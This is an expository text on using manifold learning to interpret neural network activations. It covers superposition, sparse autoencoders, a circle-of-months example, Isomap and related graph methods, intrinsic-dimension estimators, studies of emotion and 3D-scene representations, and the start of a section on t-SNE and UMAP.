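# Manifold learning as a way to interpret what neural networks represent

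## Activations, linear features and manifolds

Manifold learning, also known as non-linear dimension reduction, is a set of methods for finding low-dimensional structure in high-dimensional data. *Manifold learning* (Meila and Zhang, 2023) describes the result as the geometric shape of a cloud of points, which helps people visualise, denoise and interpret the data. Biologists apply these methods to gene measurements from single cells, and interpretability researchers, who try to work out what neural networks compute and how, apply them to activations.

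An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or part of a word). If a layer produces 4,096 numbers, each token becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes this as a sum in which the residual stream after layer 20 equals the token's starting vector plus everything the first twenty layers added.

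A researcher can learn little from one point, but a few thousand points, taken for example from texts that mention dates, form a cloud with a shape. Feature extraction is the search for a few quantities that describe where a point lies in the cloud. Researchers hope that these quantities match concepts, meaning properties that a person would recognise, such as the month. A feature is the structure in activation space that encodes a concept, and people also use the word for a method's estimate of that structure. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers cannot simply treat each neuron as a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the axes of the residual stream also have no special standing, because one could apply an invertible linear map to its vectors, undo the map in the weights that read them, and have the same network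 with different axes.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from the early twentieth century and is still the usual first step. One subtracts the mean from every activation, computes the covariance matrix (a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together) and takes its eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to one another, and each comes with an eigenvalue, the variance of the data along it. Keeping the q directions with the largest variance gives the approximation

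h ≈ μ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_q v_q

where h is the activation, μ the mean, v₁ to v_q the directions, and a₁ to a_q the point's coordinates along them. No other linear map to q dimensions keeps more variance or rebuilds the data with a smaller squared error, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, note. Analysts commonly keep 10 to 100 components when further computation follows, and two or three when they want a plot. The use on neural networks is old as well: Barez and colleagues trace it to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network through a sentence, word by word.

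PCA ranks directions by variance, which is a poor guide to meaning. A concept that appears in one text in ten thousand adds almost nothing to the covariance matrix, even if it matters a great deal in that text. PCA also finds at most d directions in a d-dimensional space, and a language model probably represents far more than d concepts.

### Linear features and superposition

Most work on features starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that each activation is a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, each representing one concept. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, if features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The strengths may be very complicated functions of the text, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths.

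The best-known evidence for linear features comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Network architecture is another reason to expect them, because a layer typically begins with a linear map. A neuron can therefore pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas a feature stored in some other way would take more layers.

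A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions, much as PCA would, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is absent four times in five, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this does less harm as features become rarer.

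Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions an activation needs to store a given number of features. They separate linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of directions) from linear accessibility (each feature can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates). If there are m possible features and at most k are active at once, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough when the decoder can be any algorithm. A linear decoder needs more. On the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough, and they prove that the number can't be much lower. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But ten times as many simultaneous features need roughly ten times the dimensions if any decoder is allowed, and roughly a hundred times if the decoder must be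 linear.

None of this proves that large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can have several unrelated meanings even in networks with room for every feature. They also describe a strong linear hypothesis, which holds that a direction is the best description of every concept. They see good support only for a weak version that covers some concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

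If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to do this. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of non-negative numbers, one for each learned unit or latent, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

z = ReLU(Wh + b),  ĥ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W and b are the encoder's learned weights and offsets, and each column of D is one latent's direction. Training minimises

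‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. One would like to penalise the number of active latents directly, but that number jumps from one integer to the next and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Designers usually fix the columns of D at length one as well; otherwise the SAE could shrink every value in z and lengthen the columns to match, which lowers the penalty without switching anything off. A popular variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest latents.

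Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the strict linear picture in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are exact sums of at most K out of M suitable directions, in sufficiently varied combinations, then any smaller set of directions that describes all the activations must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. The theory predicts that larger SAEs keep the common features that smaller ones find. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, and about 70% of the features in the SAEs with about 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, while for PCA the overlap was mostly 0% and at most 15%. This is decent evidence that many directions are not just accidents of training, but it leaves open how the directions relate to one another. A direction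 for "March" could recur in every SAE and still be one point on a curve of months.

### Features with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the linear hypothesis into two claims: that every feature lies along a line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They keep only the second. In their multidimensional version, an activation is a sum of terms V_i f_i, where f_i is a vector with a few components instead of a single number, and the columns of the matrix V_i span a low-dimensional subspace. Different features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so superposition still applies.

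Engels and colleagues require a multi-dimensional feature to be irreducible, because otherwise any two one-dimensional features would trivially form a "two-dimensional feature". A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places. A feature is also reducible if it splits into parts that never occur together, such as a separate axis for each breed of dog.

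A feature of this kind still counts as linear under the definition Chris Olah defended in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He acknowledged that the original definition had combined two ideas, and argued for keeping only the mathematical one, in which features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling. Each value of a feature then has its own ray out from zero, and a continuous feature is a continuous family of rays. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) accordingly writes the activation as a sum of terms ρ·v, where ρ is how strongly the feature is present and v is a unit vector in the feature's subspace that depends on the feature's value. The old hypothesis is the special case where v never changes. When v changes with the value, it can trace a curve, and the representation is then both curved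 and linear in Olah's sense.

### Manifolds

A manifold is a shape that looks flat at small scale. More exactly, according to *Unsupervised Metric Learning in Presence of Missing Data* (2018), a set is an n-dimensional manifold if every point has a neighbourhood that maps one to one onto n-dimensional flat space, continuously in both directions. The standard example is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, where each small patch still looks like part of a plane.

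A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) records an older usage in which the term meant the dimension of the subspace that the data lie in, which is a different number when the data are curved. The dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold is better called its ambient dimension, though many authors use "ambient" for the whole surrounding space. The Swiss roll has intrinsic dimension two and ambient dimension three.

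Curvature also affects how far apart points are. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold. Points that are close in the surrounding space can be far apart by this measure, as *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) stresses. For example, two points on neighbouring layers of the Swiss roll can be separated by a small gap even though the path between them along the sheet is long.

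Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, combine these ideas in a model of activations. Each active concept contributes one point from its own manifold, and the activation is the sum of these points. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace of modest dimension. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope. They observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, but whether real activations satisfy the strict definition is an open problem.

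### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose that a layer encodes the month in a two-dimensional subspace, with January at 0 degrees on a circle, February at 30, March at 60 and so on to December at 330. The activation for the month at angle θ is

h(θ) = μ + r·cos θ·u + r·sin θ·v

where r is the radius and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors somewhere in the 4,096-dimensional space. The circle has intrinsic dimension one and ambient dimension two. It is irreducible too, since however one rotates the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

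If the data contain the same number of examples of each month, the variance is r²/2 along u, r²/2 along v and zero in every direction perpendicular to both. PCA therefore finds exactly two components with nonzero variance, and they span the plane of u and v. Because the two variances are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane is an equally valid choice of components, so the first component may point at January or between two months.

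No single direction gives the months in order. Along u the coordinate is r·cos θ, so March at 60 degrees and November at 300 degrees get the same value, since both angles have a cosine of one half. Tilting the direction ten degrees towards February breaks such ties, but the months then come out as January, February, December, March, November, April, October, May, September, June, August, July. Any projection onto one direction rises once and falls once around the circle, so it always mixes the two halves of the year together.

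The two coordinates together determine the angle through an arctangent. This formula is nonlinear, and it works only if we already know that the curve is a circle and where its centre is. A linear method can find the subspace that contains a curve without giving the position along it.

Linear detectors do surprisingly well here. The projection onto March's direction is r for March and 0.87r for February and April, so a threshold between the two values isolates March, and the same method works for the other eleven months. Someone with twelve accurate detectors could easily conclude that the network has twelve separate month features, because the order of the months shows up only in how the detectors overlap.

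As on the Swiss roll, the straight-line distance between two points is close to the distance along the manifold only when the points are near each other. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius r, January and February are 0.518r apart in a straight line and 0.524r apart along the circle. January and July are 2r apart in a straight line but 3.14r apart along the circle.

In practice, a curve need not lie in a plane, and Modell and colleagues explain why it might bend further. If later layers use only a single quantity z from the feature, a plain arc is enough. If they also have to read z², z³ and so on up to the power p, each linearly, the curve can supply them by winding through p + 2 dimensions, while its intrinsic dimension stays at one. Olah warns in the Anthropic note that people may therefore mistake the later principal components for noise when they carry part of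 the geometry.

### What manifold learning can supply

PCA is still useful for reducing thousands of dimensions to a moderate number before applying a non-linear method. *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022) justifies this step by showing that, under a simple statistical model, the principal component scores of high-dimensional data gather around a manifold with the same topology as the hidden variables.

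People often use the non-linear method to make a picture. The method assigns each point a few coordinates, called its embedding, and plotting two of them gives a scatter plot. De Bodt and colleagues class such plots as a way of generating hypotheses, which then need a separate test because an embedding in so few dimensions usually distorts the data. For example, if the months form a ring in a plot, that is a reason to look for a ring in the original activations.

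A coordinate is a stronger result because it gives each activation a number for its position along the curve. One can check it by withholding the month labels from the method and seeing whether its numbers run in calendar order, up to the choice of starting point and direction. Even a perfect order doesn't establish the spacing. Showing that April lies twice as far from June as from May requires an independent measure of how far apart the concept's values are. Modell and colleagues prove that lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the concept if, for nearby values, cosine similarity falls with the distance between them according to one fixed rule. One can test that condition by plotting similarity against the number of months between each pair.

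A reusable extractor is a function that takes an activation from a new text and returns its coordinate. PCA and autoencoders learn such a function, but many of the best-known manifold-learning methods only assign coordinates to the points they were fitted on. The relevant evidence for an extractor is its accuracy on texts that weren't used to fit it. Even an accurate extractor could be detecting a pattern that the network doesn't use. To rule that out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by steering, where they move an activation along the supposed curve during a run and check whether the output changes to match.

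## Recovering coordinates from a graph of neighbours

Isomap, a method that Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in the late 1990s, estimates geodesic distances, which are distances along a manifold, by adding up short straight-line steps between nearby points. It first builds a neighbour graph, which links each data point to its k nearest points and gives each link a length equal to the straight-line distance between its ends. It then finds the shortest path through the graph between every pair of points and uses the length of that path as the estimate of the geodesic distance between them.

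The last step turns the table of distances into coordinates. It uses classical multidimensional scaling (MDS), a technique from the 1950s. If S is the table of squared distances between n points, one computes

B = −½ J S J,  with J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying by J on both sides is known as double centring, because it subtracts the mean of every row and every column. For a single entry this comes to

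b_ij = −½ (s_ij − mean of row i − mean of column j + mean of the whole table)

The formula works because the squared distance between x_i and x_j equals |x_i|² + |x_j|² − 2x_i·x_j. Each of the first two terms depends on only one of the points, so centring removes them, and multiplying by −½ leaves the dot products between the centred points. The coordinates of point i are the i-th entries of the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. If the table contains straight-line distances, the result is the same as PCA's, as de Bodt and colleagues point out, so Isomap is in effect PCA with path lengths in place of straight-line distances.

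### Twelve months in four dimensions

A flat circle of months is an easy case, since PCA already finds its plane. Suppose instead that a layer places the month with angle t at

(cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t) / √2

in a four-dimensional subspace, with 30 degrees per month as before. The curve is still a closed loop with an intrinsic dimension of one, but it now bends so much that it passes close to itself.

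| Months apart | Straight line | Path, k = 2 | Path, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 3.19 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 4.26 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 5.32 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 6.39 | 3.35 |

Measured in a straight line, January is closer to May than to March. PCA doesn't help, because it finds four components with a variance of exactly 0.25 each. There is no reason to plot one pair of components over another, and any two-dimensional projection loses half the variance.

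With k = 2, each month's nearest neighbours are the months just before and after it, and the graph is a ring. The path length between two months now grows steadily with the number of months separating them. Every row of S has a mean of 13.8, so the entry of B for January and February is −½(1.13 − 13.8) = 6.3, and the entry for January and July is −½(40.8 − 13.8) = −13.5. The two largest eigenvalues of B are both 50.8 and the next two are 6.8. The first two coordinates put the months on a circle in calendar order, although the method used no labels. Some of the smaller eigenvalues are negative because no set of points in flat space has exactly these path lengths as its distances.

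With k = 4, the graph also links months that are four apart, and the path from January to May drops from 4.26 to 1.22. The largest pair of eigenvalues (8.7, against 7.7 for the next pair) now belongs to the coordinates cos 3t and sin 3t. Months four apart, such as January, May and September, have the same values of both, so a two-dimensional Isomap plot would show four points with three months at each.

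The largest safe k depends on how densely the data cover the curve. With one activation for each of the 365 days of the year on this same curve, any k up to 70 would link only days at most 35 days apart, and the ring would stay intact. Noise makes shortcut edges more likely, and de Bodt and colleagues warn that Isomap's distances are very sensitive to them. A single false link between January and July cuts the path between them from 6.39 to 2.00 and shortens many other paths.

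### Laplacian eigenmaps, diffusion maps and locally linear embedding

Several other methods start from the same graph but skip the shortest paths. In Laplacian eigenmaps, one records the links in a matrix W, where w_ij is either 1 for linked points or a weight that shrinks with distance, such as exp(−|x_i − x_j|²/ε). The degree matrix D is diagonal and holds the sum of each row of W, and the graph Laplacian is L = D − W. For a list z that gives one number to each point,

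zᵀLz = ½ Σ w_ij (z_i − z_j)²

summed over all i and j. This quantity is small when linked points get similar numbers. Giving every point the same number makes it zero, which is useless, so one solves Lz = λDz, discards the constant solution and keeps the solutions with the next smallest λ.

On the ring of months, with weights of 1, these next two solutions are cos t and sin t, so this method also recovers the circle. When k = 4, it fails as Isomap does, because both methods rely on a graph with the wrong links. The best solutions are then cos 3t and sin 3t, which again place the months on only four points.

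Diffusion maps replace the shortest path with a random walk. Dividing each row of W by its sum gives P = D⁻¹W, whose entries are the probabilities of stepping from one point to another, and Pᵗ gives the probabilities after t steps (t is now a number of steps, not an angle). If P has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and right eigenvectors ψ₁, ψ₂, …, leaving out the constant one, the coordinates of a point x are

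(λ₁ᵗψ₁(x), λ₂ᵗψ₂(x), …, λ_lᵗψ_l(x))

Two points are close in these coordinates if walks that start from them tend to end up in the same places. Suppose a walker on the ring of months stays put or moves to either neighbour, each with probability one third. The first two nontrivial eigenvalues are both 0.91, and the next two are both 0.67. After ten steps these shrink to 0.39 and 0.02, so the first two coordinates, which place the months on a circle, are almost all that remains. Walks also average over many routes, so one bad link does less damage than it does to a shortest path. Some ways of normalising the matrix cancel out differences in how densely the data cover the manifold, which is useful if the texts mention December far more often than February.

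Locally linear embedding finds the weights, adding up to one, that best rebuild each point from its neighbours. It then looks for low-dimensional coordinates that the same weights rebuild as well as possible. On the ring, each month is best approximated by an equal mix of its two neighbours, and the coordinates that best fit these weights again form a flat circle.

M-PHATE is an early use of these ideas on neural networks. It is based on PHATE, a plotting method that applies MDS to the logarithms of the diffusion probabilities. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Charles and colleagues, 2019) adapted PHATE to follow a network through training. The points were hidden units instead of inputs, and each unit's position was its list of activations on a sample of inputs. The graph linked similar units within the same epoch (one pass through the training data), and linked each unit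 to itself in other epochs. On a digit classifier with three layers of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs, M-PHATE preserved 26% of each unit's ten nearest neighbours within an epoch. Isomap preserved 11% on the same graph and 6% when run in the standard way.

They also trained networks on a series of tasks. Networks whose units kept their groupings when the task changed tended to have the lowest final loss, with a correlation of −0.94 on handwritten digits and −0.86 on small colour photographs. This is useful for diagnosing training, but a map of units has no coordinate for the month or any other concept in the input.

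### Estimating the number of coordinates

With all these methods, the user must decide how many coordinates to keep. Intrinsic-dimension estimators offer some guidance. Facco and colleagues devised one of the simplest, which uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis written in 2022, explains and extends this estimator.

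Suppose that the points scatter evenly at small scales. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball whose radius is smaller by a factor μ has a volume smaller by μᵈ, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. On a line, half of all points have a ratio above 2. In ten dimensions only about one in a thousand does. The probability density of the ratio is dμ⁻ᵈ⁻¹, and for N points the log-likelihood is

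N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

For five points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0, the logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.262, 0.405 and 0.693. They add up to 1.639, so the estimated dimension d is 5/1.639, or about 3.05. The usual large-sample 95% margin is 1.96·d/√N, which is 2.7 here, so five points are too few for a precise estimate. With 10,000 points, the margin would be about 2% of the estimate.

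The estimator fails when each of the twelve months is represented by a single average. Each month's two nearest neighbours are then equally far away, so every ratio of their distances is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the estimate is infinite. The estimator assumes random scatter, so it needs individual activations.

Noise usually raises the estimated dimension. Doimo shows this with 20,000 points on a spiral in the plane, a one-dimensional curve, after adding a little random noise to each coordinate. The estimate is two when the typical distance between neighbours is smaller than the noise, because at that scale the points fill a patch of the plane, and one when the distance is more than ten times the noise. To correct for this, he uses more distant neighbours, for example the ratio of the distances to the 32nd and 16th nearest neighbours, and looks for a range of scales over which the estimate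 stays the same.

The best-known early measurement across layers is from 2019, when Alessio Ansuini and colleagues found that in image classifiers the dimension rises over the first layers and then falls towards the output. Later work suggests that the fall depends on the task. Doimo studied Image GPT, a model trained to generate images, and found that its dimension is lowest in the middle of the network. Unlike a classifier, which outputs a category, Image GPT has to produce pixels in its final layers. In the middle layers, an image's nearest neighbours tend to show the same kind of object, even though the model was trained without labels.

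A single number for the dimension can also hide changes in shape. In ResNet152, an image classifier, Doimo found that the activations form one cloud at layer 34, split into animals and objects at about layer 97 and split into the final classes at about layer 140. A neighbour graph on the late layers may therefore fall into separate pieces. Isomap then has no path between pieces, and Laplacian eigenmaps tend to shrink each piece almost to a point, as de Bodt and colleagues saw with mouse brain cells.

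### An activation sums many features

The main obstacle to using these methods on a language model is that an activation encodes much more than the month. If the activation is a sum of features, each with its own manifold in its own subspace, the dimensions of those manifolds add up. For example, if month, time of day and politeness vary independently, the activations fill a three-dimensional set. A dimension estimator may correctly return three, but this doesn't identify which coordinate is which.

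A text's other features also affect which texts are its neighbours. Suppose that two texts differ in a hundred other coordinates by independent, normally distributed amounts with a variance of one. These differences add about 100 to the squared distance between the texts, give or take 14, while the month adds between 1.1 and 4 on the winding curve above. The nearest neighbours of a text about March will therefore be texts that resemble it in other ways, and the neighbour graph will contain hardly any information about the calendar.

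In principle, a large enough collection of texts would contain a near-copy about April for every text about March, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Covering twelve positions along each coordinate takes 12 activations for one coordinate, 1,728 for three independent coordinates and about 62 billion for ten. Only a few features may be active in any one text, which reduces the number needed, but different texts activate different features.

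De Bodt and colleagues computed two-dimensional embeddings of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers from a language model. Laplacian eigenmaps gave a plot that was hard to interpret, and they think this was probably because the data had no prominent continuous structure. The first two principal components accounted for less than 7% of the variance in the Wikipedia data. They also tried 20,300 cells from growing brain tissue, where one process dominated the variation, and there the first coordinate of Laplacian eigenmaps followed the age of the tissue.

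Researchers therefore isolate a concept before they look for its shape. One way is to write prompts from a template, such as "The meeting is in March", and change only the month. This removes most other variation, but the curve they find could be specific to sentences about meetings, and the months could be arranged differently in ordinary text.

Another way is to collect varied texts for each month and average their activations. Unrelated features cancel out if they are equally common in every month's texts, but they often aren't. Texts about December mention snow and presents, for example, and the December average will include some of that. Averaging also leaves only twelve points, so it can't show whether individual activations lie between the months.

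A third approach uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One picks out the latents that respond to months and rebuilds each activation from those latents alone, as Engels and colleagues did with groups of latents that had similar directions. This keeps the individual texts separate, but it assumes that the SAE captured the whole curve and that the chosen group includes every relevant latent. A missing latent could leave a gap in a ring that is actually closed.

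Methods that use templates and averages require the researcher to choose the concept and list its values in advance. They can show how a network arranges the months, but they can't reveal that it represents months. Automatically grouping latents avoids part of this problem, because the researcher can find the groups before naming them.

### Emotions

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, compared Isomap with classical MDS on representations of emotion, a concept whose shape psychologists have studied for decades. They used GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 Reddit comments that human raters labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They asked two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, to pick each comment's emotion from a list, and averaged each layer's activations over the prompt's tokens. They kept only the comments that the model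 classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. They then kept only emotions with at least 100 such comments, which left 20 for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

The distance between two emotions was the accuracy, on held-out comments, of a linear classifier trained to tell them apart, rather than a direct measurement between activations. Joy and anger are far apart if the classifier rarely confuses them.

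In the two-dimensional MDS plots the emotions form a V, with neutral at the tip, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Psychologists have drawn the same V with pleasantness on one axis and intensity on the other, since strong feelings tend to be either pleasant or unpleasant. The plots agreed with people's ratings of emotion words significantly better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Choi and Weber also found significant agreement when they used the cosine distance between average activations, so the layout doesn't depend on the classifiers.

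Choi and Weber compared Isomap with MDS using trustworthiness, a score from 0 to 1 for the extent to which neighbours in an embedding were also neighbours in the original data. With a single coordinate, Isomap scored higher by an average of 0.155 for Gemma and 0.099 for Mistral. It appears to unroll the V into a line that runs from one arm through neutral to the other. With two or more coordinates, the difference was always below 0.03. Two dimensions are enough to draw the V without unrolling it. They conclude that the curvature is modest and that linear methods remain a reasonable basis for analysis.

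Even the modest curvature is uncertain. They report that Isomap's distances were 1.00 to 1.80 times the MDS distances for Gemma and 0.80 to 1.42 times for Mistral, leaving out the top and bottom tenth. A path is never shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the ratios below one must come from how they measured or embedded the distances. Ratios above one could also arise without curvature. A classifier's accuracy can't exceed 1, so three emotions spaced evenly along a straight line might have distances of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The path through the middle emotion would then be 1.8 times the direct distance.

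The same ceiling affects the estimate of how many dimensions the emotions occupy. The estimate is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals m if m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. It was about 17 for Gemma. But Gemma's average accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer, which makes most of the distances similar, and twenty points at equal distances would have a ratio of 19.

Choi and Weber also tried using the V to steer a larger model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They pushed its activations towards joy or anger, either directly or through neutral, and had three people rate twenty sentences from each condition on scales of one to ten. If the activations need to stay near the V, the detour through neutral should give more coherent text. Sentences steered towards anger were almost unreadable either way, with average coherence of 2.47 for the direct route and 2.40 for the detour. For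 joy, the detour only weakened the effect, lowering the rating for positive tone from 7.88 to 6.70. Direct steering did change the emotion of the text, but this experiment gives no evidence that following the V works better.

### Objects in a scene

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can represent one feature so strongly that it obscures another. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, rendered short videos of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders at random places on a floor, and recorded the activations for each object in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. In a middle layer of the Qwen model, an object's colour accounted for 11.9% of the total squared size of the activations and its position for 0.085%. Swapping the objects' colours without moving them changed 41% of the Qwen model's answers about which object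 was closer to another, while swapping their positions changed 49%.

To isolate position they assumed that an object's activation is a sum,

h = u(identity) + v(position) + noise

and averaged the activations of, say, the red cube over many scenes. Because the cube's position is random, its contribution should cancel out and leave u. They did this for all 24 combinations of colour and shape and removed the 23 directions that these averages span. Afterwards a classifier could guess the colour only 13% of the time, about as often as by chance. The match between similarity in the activations and nearness in the scene reached a correlation of 0.61, against 0.31 when they removed only four directions. The method relies on colour and position combining by addition. It also deletes any part of the position signal that happens to lie in the same 23 directions.

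Wang and Gao then brought in Laplacian eigenmaps, but in an unusual role. They built the graph from the true positions of the objects, not from the activations, and computed

E = ½ Σ w_ij |h_i − h_j|²

which is the quantity that Laplacian eigenmaps keep small, with whole activations in place of single numbers. It is low if objects that are close in the scene have similar activations. Compared with shuffled objects, it was lowest in the middle layers. They also prove that if one minimises E while preventing the activations from collapsing to a point, the principal components of the result are exactly the eigenvectors of L. With many objects spread evenly through a cube, those eigenvectors approach stretched versions of the three spatial coordinates.

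The theorem describes an ideal set of activations and doesn't show that the pretrained models have them. The scenes also don't test all three dimensions, because every object rests on a flat floor and its height depends only on its size. To check for a causal effect, Wang and Gao fitted a linear probe to predict an object's position from its activation, then pushed activations along the probe's direction for left and right. The probe's prediction moved the expected way in 54 of 60 trials. This is weak evidence about the model, because the direction came from the probe itself and they didn't test whether the model's answers changed.

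They also added E, times a constant, to the usual loss and fine-tuned both models for 500 steps on the synthetic scenes. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about real videos, the Qwen model scored 35.6%, against 29.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same scenes, and InternVL3 scored 42.4% against 36.7%. The largest gain for Qwen was on easy questions about relative direction, from 47.9% to 60.0%. When the constant was too large, the Qwen model scored only 28.6%. So a representation that keeps neighbouring objects together seems to help with spatial questions, although the extra training may have created much of that structure rather than strengthened a map the models already had.

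## Mapping activations in two dimensions with t-SNE and UMAP

Isomap and diffusion maps are designed to reproduce distances measured along or through a neighbour graph. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it in a plot, and they largely ignore how far away everything else is. De Bodt and colleagues explain that this often works better on high-dimensional data because the distances between points tend to be so similar that no arrangement in a plane can reproduce them, but some points are still nearer than others. But the gaps and positions in the resulting plot are hard to interpret.

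### How t-SNE places points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It first turns distances into probabilities. For each point i, every other point j gets an affinity

p(j|i) = exp(−|x_i − x_j|²/2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−|x_i − x_k|²/2σ_i²)

where the sum runs over all points k other than i. Suppose that there are only two other points, at distances 1 and 2, and that σ_i = 1. The exponentials are 0.607 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum gives affinities of 0.82 and 0.18.

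The width σ_i determines how far the neighbourhood of point i reaches. The user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm finds the σ_i that gives each point that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the affinities. If a point divides its affinity equally among 30 others, its perplexity is 30, so one can think of perplexity as the effective number of neighbours. In the example above, it is 1.6. σ_i is smaller for points in crowded regions than for isolated points.

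The algorithm then averages the two directions, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n for n points, so that the affinities of all pairs add up to one. In the plot, where point i has the position y_i, the corresponding quantity is

q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. The numerator is the curve of a Student-t distribution, which falls off much more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. This is van der Maaten and Hinton's remedy for crowding. Hundreds of points can be equally far from one another in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but at most three can in a plane. With a bell curve exp(−d²), two points whose similarity should be a hundredth of the maximum would sit 2.1 units apart. With the Student-t curve they sit 9.9 units apart, and the extra distance leaves room for closer neighbours in between.

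Finally, t-SNE moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij/q_ij)

This loss penalises separating neighbours much more than placing dissimilar activations together. A pair of neighbours that the plot separates, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, adds 0.046 to the loss. A dissimilar pair that the plot places together, with the values swapped, adds −0.0005. The second error still raises the loss indirectly, usually by a small amount, because the q values must add up to one and a higher q for this pair leaves less for the others.

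The algorithm minimises the loss by gradient descent. During an opening phase called early exaggeration, it multiplies the p values to pull neighbours together quickly. The loss has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different plots.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds a weighted neighbour graph. Each point i has links to its k nearest points, with weights

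w(j|i) = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i)/σ_i)

where d_ij is the distance from i to j, ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i again adapts to the local density. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The weights for the two directions combine as w_ij = w(j|i) + w(i|j) − w(j|i)·w(i|j), which is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. Weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.7.

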